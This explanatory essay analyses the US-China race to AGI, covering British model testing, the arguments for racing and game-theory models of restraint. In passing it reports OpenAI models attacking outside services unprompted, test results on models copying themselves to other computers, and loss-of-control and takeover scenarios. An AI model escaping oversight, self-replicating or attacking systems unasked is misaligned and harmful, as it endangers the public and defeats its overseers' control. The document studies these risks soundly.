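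The incident channel is probably the most useful of these steps. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American computers, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Beijing could prevent retaliation. The channel costs very little and would help however likely AGI is. Its value depends on whether officials would admit to an embarrassing accident, and there is reason to doubt they would. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

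### Britain tests other countries' models

Britain has an active AI industry, but no British-owned company builds the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government has concentrated on finding out what those models can do. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to emphasise dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year. It has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on companies' cooperation.

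The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of more than 30 models over two years. On one set of cybersecurity tasks suited to beginners, the success rate rose from about 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. On simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, it rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests gave officials a measurement they could follow from year to year, but did not show that any model would try to escape or could do so outside a laboratory.

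Testing other people's models is almost pure preparation, because it does not make them arrive sooner and gives rivals little to fear. The British government also cares about economic competition. In January 2025 it promised to increase public computing power for AI research twentyfold by 2030, which is more an attempt to benefit from AI than to reach AGI first.

Britain also plans for futures it does not expect. In 2023 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, AI systems are highly capable but unpredictable. In another, called "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. As advocates of robust planning recommend, ministers can check a policy against each scenario without saying which they think is most likely.

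The government does give probabilities for other dangers. Its National Risk Register sorts possible emergencies, such as pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks, into five bands of likelihood, from below 0.2 percent to above 25 percent. But the government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that can make other dangers worse, and gives it no score. This avoids false precision, but it also means a minister can't use the register to compare loss of control of AI with an emergency such as a pandemic.

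A government can justify a small budget without a precise estimate of the risk. If losing control of AI would cost Britain £1 trillion (an invented figure), the institute's £66 million would pay for itself in any year when it lowered the chance of that loss by about 1 in 15,000. An official who thinks AGI is improbable could still believe the institute achieves that, which may be why Britain has funded it without a probability estimate.

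## The case for putting the race first, premise by premise

Britain can concentrate on testing other countries' models partly because few people expect a British company to build AGI first. The United States has several companies that might, and some people urge its government to put being first before everything else. Their argument has four premises: the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage; a rival is racing and will not stop; a lead would allow time to make AI safe; and losing would be worse than any risk taken to win.

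### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the argument, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027. He argued that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. These systems would accelerate every field of science and technology and so give their owner a decisive military advantage.

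Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose technology was a few decades ahead destroyed Iraq's large army and lost very few soldiers. Superintelligence might open a gap of that size within a few years. In part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", he predicts that the US government will start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". He also wants a comfortable lead for safety reasons, so that the United States can slow down at the most dangerous moment.

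Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the United States to stay ahead, but has spent the autumn of 2026 calling for slower development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and in July a group of OpenAI's models attacked outside services without being asked to. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay proposes placing external evaluators inside each company, then agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

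Under this proposal, democracies should slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which quotes the essay's passage on China. Amodei writes there that China could use a lead to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

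The November essay also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise would conflict with the September limit if AI looked unsafe and China had caught up, because the limit would then allow no slowing. Amodei therefore accepts much of the case for a race, but not the premise that losing is worse than any risk.

### Would the first country to reach AGI dominate the others?

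The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would allow a reliable strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, and he uses North Korea to explain why that matters. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he notes that North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not changed this or forced North Korea to give up its own. An economic boom from AGI would not help the United States conquer North Korea either.

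To overturn nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks the enemy has too many countermeasures. For example, a general can choose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no computer can predict the result without detailed data on the toss. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the shielded country's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs.

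Fearon admits he has no answer to some imaginable powers, such as brainwashing a rival's leaders. But he compares arguments that allow AGI any power at all to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He adds that if AGI did confer godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's argument is convincing about the invasion of nuclear powers, but it doesn't rule out other dangers. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. A country could also fall permanently behind in wealth. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes how an early lead in AGI could become permanent if the leader reinvests the profits from its AI in better AI. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American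 Competition for the Soul of AI* objects that dominance requires a breakthrough the leader can defend, and that even many optimistic researchers doubt AI will suddenly improve itself so much that no one else can catch up. METR's findings at Anthropic have weakened the objection about self-improvement, but a leader would still have to stop others from copying its breakthrough.

How long the lead lasts matters as much as its size. Let L be the number of months before a rival has comparable AI, and D the number of months the leader needs to turn its own AI into usable power. The leader can gain a decisive advantage only if

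L > D.

If a state has a one-year lead in AGI but needs two years to build drone factories, its rival will have AGI before the first drones are ready. A cyberattack needs no factory, so it might take only a few weeks to prepare. That makes cyberattack the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, although Fearon expects that it would disable a nuclear power's command systems only temporarily.

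*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the contest between the United States and China into phases, from a time when neither country has AGI to a time when both do. Lasting dominance depends on what the leader can do while it alone has AGI. CNAS (2026) notes that researchers have studied how AGI would affect the competition less rigorously than how likely it is to be achieved, so nobody should be confident about how long that middle phase would last.

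Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, writes that leading AI companies are far from ready to keep out skilled state hackers. But a thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. If China stole an American AGI but had only a tenth as much computing power as the United States to run it, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. Theft would therefore wipe out a lead in ideas more easily than a lead in computing power.

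### Is China racing, and would it stop?

Many American politicians treat it as an established fact that China is racing to AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said at a hearing that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*). Treasury Secretary Bessent sounded calmer in May 2026, when he told reporters that China was second and "trailing substantially" (IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). A month later he said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead. Both statements could be true, but if China is trailing substantially, the United States has time to find out whether it is racing.

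Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to superintelligence is mostly American-made. In a 2026 paper, he and three colleagues describe technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Companies can use the story to argue for lighter regulation or cheaper electricity, whether or not it is true.

Lohn (2026) gave a similar warning to the commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. He testified that it would be a mistake to assume China shares the American "fixation on being at the bleeding edge". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* suggests that China might not share it, because the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and AGI. That gives China good reason to compete in cheaper models, wider adoption and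 robots instead.

Advocates of racing can reply that China may still decide to race. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected China to make extraordinary efforts once its leaders recognized the importance of AGI, but he didn't claim that it was already racing at full speed. The talk of self-improving AI at Chinese companies fits that prediction. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 might fit it too, although its warning of human extinction makes it less likely to signal the start of a race. The evidence that the Chinese state is racing now is weak, but that doesn't justify much confidence about what it will do in 2028.

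The claim that China would not stop is harder to judge, because nobody has offered it terms it could easily accept. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry criticised the plan in Amodei's September essay, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports a similar response from the foreign ministry. But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to restrict China's access to data centres abroad. A government could reject that package and still be willing to slow down on equal terms.

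Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's plan within a day, but the American and Chinese governments did not. The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), he argues that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal under which both countries would pace their AI development.

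A lead may be useful in such negotiations. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That is a good argument for keeping some lead, but a country that refuses to slow down on any terms can't use its lead to gain concessions.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

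A country two years ahead could stop for a year to study its models and still finish first. Anthropic reasons this way in calling for democracies to secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

But a bigger lead does not always mean more total time for safety work. Suppose that, without a crash programme, the United States would reach AGI in 2034 and China in 2036. With a crash programme, the United States gets there in 2030, but China responds, copies some of the results and arrives in 2033. The American lead has grown from two years to three, but if the United States uses its whole lead for safety work, it now has to finish that work by 2033 instead of 2036.

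One reply is that a year of research on advanced models is more useful than a year on primitive ones. Amodei writes that studying the alignment of the models of 2023, when people first proposed a pause, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Even so, a country that wants time for safety does better to delay its rival than to speed up. That is the best argument for the chip restrictions Amodei wants, provided they do not lead China to start a crash programme.

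The leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and the evidence on this is mixed. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. So a leading company will give up some time voluntarily, and investors won't necessarily punish it. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

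Brundage describes pressure in the other direction. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies had also cut outside testing of new models to days or weeks, though two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain some of the change. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei's own company is winning the commercial race, and questions whether the industry should be left to police itself.

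Governments have also been bad at using a lead to slow down. The United States was far ahead of Germany from 1942, but did not slow the Manhattan Project when it learned this. It also kept building missiles after satellites had shown that the Soviets were behind. Slowing down is difficult partly because a government rarely knows how large its lead is. If officials think they are 12 months ahead but might be only three, they will probably not risk a delay of more than three months.

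Theft would be even worse for the plan. If spies steal a model's weights while its developers are pausing to make it safe, the thief can run the model without waiting. Aschenbrenner warned that American safety work would be mostly irrelevant if others stole the weights. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which describes the leading laboratories as already penetrated, implies that their lead is not secure enough to allow such a pause. Guarding the weights should therefore come before any attempt to speed up, and it would be worth doing even if the government never attempted to speed up.

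Verification could provide time that does not depend on having a lead. *Akash's Shortform* quotes a statement from Anthropic's research institute that it expects the company would slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. No system for verifying this exists yet, and it would have to cover several countries and catch anyone who continued in secret.

### Is losing worse than any risk?

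Few people say that losing the race would be worse than any risk, but some talk as if they believe it. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) endorses Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. If that were literally true, nobody would need to ask how likely AGI is or how dangerous the race would be.

The earlier invented figures can show why. If AGI arrives, there is a 6 percent chance that a rival uses it to dominate everyone else, and a 10 percent chance that humans lose control of it. Suppose that racing halves the chance of domination to 3 percent but raises the chance of losing control. On a scale where loss of control costs 100 and domination costs 50, the crash programme itself costs 0.1. The net value of racing is then

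(chance of AGI) × (0.03 × 50 − rise in chance of losing control × 100) − 0.1.

The table gives the result for different odds. A positive number favours racing.

| Chance of AGI | Loss of control rises by 0.5 points | Rises by 1.5 points | Rises by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| 50 percent | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.85 |
| 90 percent | +0.80 | −0.10 | −1.45 |

If racing adds little danger, it becomes worthwhile once the chance of AGI passes 10 percent. If it adds 3 points, racing is a mistake at any odds of AGI, and a worse one as those odds rise. Growing more confident that AGI is coming is therefore a reason to favor racing only if the race adds little danger.

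If the harm from domination is instead set at 10,000, to represent the belief that losing is worse than any risk, every number in the table becomes positive. Racing would still be the better choice even if it raised the chance of losing control from 10 to 90 percent and the chance of AGI were only 5 percent. The probabilities no longer affect the decision, as in Pascal's mugging. The figure also implies that Chinese domination would be 100 times worse than losing control of AI, which could kill everyone in both countries.

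One could reasonably rate the harm of domination above 50. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as losing control would accept up to 3 extra points of danger to halve the chance of domination, ignoring the cost of the programme. But the harm also depends on what the winner would do. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, and notes Amodei's view that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression. This is only partly reassuring, because a government with unmatched power might behave differently from one that other countries can resist. If Fearon is right, however, even that government could not conquer a nuclear-armed America.

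A better argument for accepting some risk is that the rival might be more careless. Beall (2025) told the House committee that superintelligence built by any country under present conditions could cause an existential crisis, but singled out a hostile country as a danger. Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

Suppose American developers have a 10 percent chance of losing control of AGI and Chinese developers 30 percent, and that China has a 30 percent chance of building it first. The overall chance of losing control is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 percent. If a race halves China's chance of being first and Americans stay just as careful, the overall chance falls to 13 percent. But if haste doubles the American risk to 20 percent, the overall chance rises to 21.5 percent. Racing increases the overall chance if it pushes the American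 risk above about 13.5 percent, so the argument works only for a country that can speed up without becoming much less careful.

Bauschard also notes that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, but assumes the state would control it when he discusses a Chinese victory. To be consistent, advocates of racing have to consider the danger of losing control in an American victory as well. Arthur Compton did the equivalent in 1942, when he weighed the risk that his own country's bomb would ignite the atmosphere against the danger of a Nazi victory.

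### Could going faster make the world safer?

Sarah Kreps favours a faster and more open race because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union often misjudged each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help once it arrives, because leaders could use it to simulate a crisis. They might learn, for example, how a blockade would look to the other side or what sanctions would do to their own economy.

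Kreps's argument depends on governments and companies seeing enough of each other's test results and computing power to track each other's progress. She concedes that a country that reveals its work could fall behind one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy for this reason. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first". A government that puts winning above everything would have a strong incentive to hide its progress, adding to the uncertainty that worries her.

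She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage, writing in the same volume, predicts that computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, a faster race could shorten the period of uncertainty only a little.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the opposite case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argue that a race would increase catastrophic risks, including the risk of nuclear war, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure at much lower risk most of the benefits people expect from racing. Racing would therefore be against a country's own interests as well as humanity's.

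Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's alternative, cooperation on AI, is hard to enforce. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Kreps's chapter, explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking an arms-control treaty would mean inspecting a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on markers, such as separate hardware, that would distinguish military systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have the better argument about the danger of racing, but governments can't rely on cooperation until a proposal like this one works.

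### What an unnecessary race would cost

A crash programme against a rival that wasn't racing would waste money, but governments can recover from that. Neglecting the adoption of AI could do more harm. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that Washington has misread the competition as a repeat of the race for the atomic bomb. Lohn testified that American companies have lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies. Even large American firms use the Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. The United States could win a race to AGI while much of the world's business runs on Chinese AI.

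A race is also hard to stop if no one has defined winning. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States needed a "metric for winning", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Until officials choose one, they can't know whether they have already won or whether the race was needed.

Secrecy would make a mistaken race harder to correct. Aschenbrenner pictures the last stage of AGI development in a SCIF, a secure room for classified work. That would help keep model weights from spies, but it would also keep out many of the independent researchers who might notice a flaw in a model or in the intelligence about China. Secrecy similarly kept the missile-gap estimates from people who could have disproved them.

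The most lasting harm might be to democracy at home. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law he reportedly believed would let him force the company to hand over its technology. A state AGI project would put far more capable systems under the control of a few officials. Fearon cites research on how a small group with an AI workforce loyal only to them could seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws alone could not restrain a president whose administration relied on superintelligence, and that courts and other overseers would need powerful AI of their own.

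Supporters of a race can answer that Chinese domination would be worse for liberty than a strong American presidency, and if China were close to winning, many people would agree. But if China turned out not to be racing, Americans would have risked their own liberty for nothing. The United States was able to cancel its nuclear-powered bomber in 1961 and reassign the engineers, but it would have much more trouble taking an AGI back from a president who wanted to keep it.

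## What racing does to the danger: the game-theory models

The estimates so far mostly treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. But each country decides how fast to go partly by guessing what the other will do, so two governments can end up in a race that neither wanted. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. It is used to find stable outcomes, in which neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers have published several models of an AI race since 2013, and the simplest need only school algebra. In these models, a small chance of AGI can either ease or intensify a race, depending on the assumptions.

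### Where the models began

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Being more careful lowers a team's chance of winning, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety a little, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

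Teams in the model also differ in their enmity toward rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, for instance because the disaster would wreck an economy the team depends on. Greater enmity weakens that preference, so the team will give up more safety to win.

More teams, more enmity between them, and information about who is ahead can all increase the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety might put it in front, which it couldn't judge without knowing its position. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study of human players in a simplified race, those who fell behind made more unsafe choices.

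The danger from racing depends heavily on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer who cuts corners risks a setback that wipes out only its own gains, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. Loss of control of AGI could ruin everybody, including careful developers, so a developer's own care protects it much less.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

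*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reduces the race to one choice for each of two countries. At the same time, each chooses either to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

The first country to get AGI receives payoff A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse or war.

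With the invented values A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, each country can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if both hold back. If one races alone, it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and the other can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The table also includes results for a higher cost, c = 3.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
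| One races alone | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When c = 1, a country does better by racing whatever the other does, since 7 beats 6 and 5 beats 3. Both therefore race and get 5, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so racing dominates whenever

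(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With these numbers the left side is 2. When c = 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, getting 6 rather than 5, but one that expects its rival to race should still race, getting 3 rather than 1. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would break an agreement even if it were certain that the other would keep it, whereas in a coordination game, each would keep the agreement if it were confident enough that the other would too. With RAND's payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. The countries need less trust in each other when both think a race is more dangerous. The threshold is two-thirds when c = 3 and one-fifth when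 c = 10.

### How a low probability can calm a race or feed it

The discussion so far has assumed that AGI is certain to arrive. RAND's second model has many rounds, and in each one AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Each earns C per round if both hold back, and D if both race. If only one races, it earns F and the other earns E.

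In the simplest version, each country picks a speed and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side is a country's gain from racing alone once AGI arrives, multiplied by the probability that AGI arrives in a given round. The right side is what the country gives up in the meantime.

With c = 1, a country that races alone gains 2 − 1 = 1 when AGI arrives. Perhaps caution earns slightly more until then, because customers trust safer products, so that C − F = 0.2. Restraint is then stable only if (1 − p)/p is below 0.2, meaning the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one in six. In this case, a low probability discourages racing because the gain is too unlikely to be worth the lost income.

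With c = 3, a country that races alone loses 1 when AGI arrives. But racing may be more profitable until then, because the fastest companies win the customers. If so, with C − F = −0.2, the result reverses, and restraint is stable only if the chance of arrival is above one in six. A low probability then encourages racing, because the catastrophe is too unlikely to deter anyone from taking the profits.

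If a round lasts a year, a one-in-six chance each year adds up to about 60 percent over five years, which was the highest estimate among the president's imaginary advisers. The other advisers, whose estimates were lower, would therefore expect restraint to hold in the first example and fail in the second. Even advisers who agreed about when AGI might come could disagree about whether that timing helps restraint hold.

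| | Caution pays better until AGI arrives | Racing pays better until AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone gains when AGI arrives | Restraint holds only if arrival is unlikely | Countries race at any odds |
| Racing alone loses when AGI arrives | Restraint can hold at any odds | Restraint holds only if arrival is likely |

The AI industry of late 2026 looks more like the right-hand column, because companies with the best models attract customers and capital. If so, doubts about AGI will not prevent a race. Greater confidence in AGI could help prevent one, but only if governments also think racing would make AGI's arrival much more dangerous.

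### Catching a cheat in time

In a further version, each country watches the other. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If interim returns are the same whatever anyone does, restraint is stable when

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

With the original numbers, including c = 1, restraint now holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one-half. Without the threat of retaliation, restraint would fail however small that chance was. The threat works because a state that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts, but faces the extra danger whenever AGI arrives.

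A round in this model is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. At a one-in-six chance of AGI per year, an agreement holds if each country can catch the other within a year. If detection takes five years, AGI has about a 60 percent chance of arriving first, and the agreement fails. Low odds of AGI and fast inspections both help a treaty by making it less likely that AGI arrives before cheating is caught.

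### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. One country, the frontrunner, may be ahead of the other, the laggard. Each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If humans lose control, both countries lose K. (The paper writes K as C, which RAND uses for something else.) A country that pauses is certain to avoid catastrophe, while one that races and wins avoids it with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85.

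The last symbol, σ, measures how much luck affects who wins. When σ is close to zero, the more capable country almost always wins. Let P be the frontrunner's chance of losing if both countries make the same choice. The frontrunner will join a mutual pause if

K ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

A similar formula gives the cost at which it would pause even if the laggard raced. For two evenly matched countries (P = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), the thresholds are as follows.

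| σ | Cost above which a country will join a mutual pause | Cost above which it will pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

At σ = 0.1, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. If the ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, the countries are in Trust, a coordination game in which each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing to trust each other.

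The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one country is well ahead. If the frontrunner would win an even contest 88 percent of the time, it pauses and the laggard races when costs are between about 1.35 and 3.56. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which is worth the risk to a country that would otherwise very likely lose. This may be the most relevant world for the United States if China is well behind.

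A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. At σ = 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.81. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits. Most of that evidence shows what experts and the public thought between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't show that the officials who would sign a moratorium have changed their minds. Two of the paper's contributors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

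The interpretation of σ has a more basic problem. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But in their model one country always gets superintelligence, and raising σ only makes it less certain which one. Even when both countries pause, one of them gets it, and gets it safely. The "pause" is therefore closer to a slow and perfectly careful race than to a moratorium, under which neither country would get superintelligence.

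### What cancels out

This model can also include the chance that superintelligence never arrives. Let *a* be the probability that it does arrive, and assume that neither country can change *a*. Every payoff is then multiplied by *a*, so the better choice is the same whether *a* is 1 percent or 99 percent. For example, if pausing was worth 0.5 and racing 0.4, then at a 10 percent chance they are worth 0.05 and 0.04, and pausing is still better.

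It stops cancelling when some costs or gains occur regardless. If a crash programme costs k whether or not AGI arrives, racing alone pays in RAND's first model only if

a × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) > k.

With c = 1 and k = 0.1, the chance of AGI has to be above 10 percent. The interim returns C and F have the same effect in the repeated game, and if they are equal, p drops out. An official therefore can't infer "we should race" from "AGI is likely", or "we should not" from "AGI is unlikely", without saying what the state would gain or lose by racing if AGI never came.

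The probability also matters if racing makes AGI arrive sooner. RAND's model omits this effect, since p is the same whether countries race or hold back. The omission is serious because AGI arriving sooner is the main harm Haydn Belfield fears from an unnecessary race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe can also drop out of a country's decision to deploy AGI. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, the first country to deploy takes almost everything, and a disaster would ruin both countries whoever caused it. Because each country faces the same ruin whether it waits or deploys, it ignores that ruin when choosing. Both may therefore deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

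RAND's payoffs contain a simple version of this result. Once the rival has accelerated, both of a country's options include the cost c, so racing is better by 2 whether c is 1 or 1,000. The two models reach different conclusions because Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have not started racing and can still both hold back. Fear of catastrophe may therefore prevent a race more easily than it can stop one already under way.

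Tan adds that even a serious accident would not end the race, because the prize would remain. Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm, and having the winner share the gains. Liability would be hard to impose on a government, and Tan accepts that nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster.

The cancellation also fails if one country's developers are more likely to lose control than the other's, as in the earlier example of careless Chinese developers. The chance of ruin then depends on who deploys first, so a country with a more careful rival can reduce it by waiting.

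### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then examine what a race would look like under these assumptions.

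If superintelligence could defeat any army, a rival such as China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. The project would be safe from attack only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. A rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret, and a race that both countries think they can win is too close to leave time for safety. If China can steal the results, the American lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

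Losing control of the AI would also be worse under these assumptions, because an AI able to overpower the Chinese army could overpower the American one. It would be more likely too, because a decisive advantage requires the AI to improve very fast, before rivals can catch up, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a well-controlled system would give its few operators enough power to overthrow their own government.

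Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

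They chose the 10, however, and a government that fears its rival more would choose a lower number. Another of their examples shows how this can lead to a race. In it, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of human extinction. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as extinction. A state concerned only with survival will choose the 10 percent risk. It would accept an agreement only if the chance of Chinese cheating fell below 10 percent, a much stricter test than one in nine.

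The argument is very strong against people who want a race because they expect a decisive advantage, but weaker against those who want a smaller lead in wealth or cyber power, which would frighten rivals less. Katzke and Futerman also think an agreement is practical because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that stand out from civilian ones. That is less convincing now that companies are building enormous data centres for ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that cheating would be harder to detect if training were spread over many sites or used more efficient methods.

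### Attacking a rival's project

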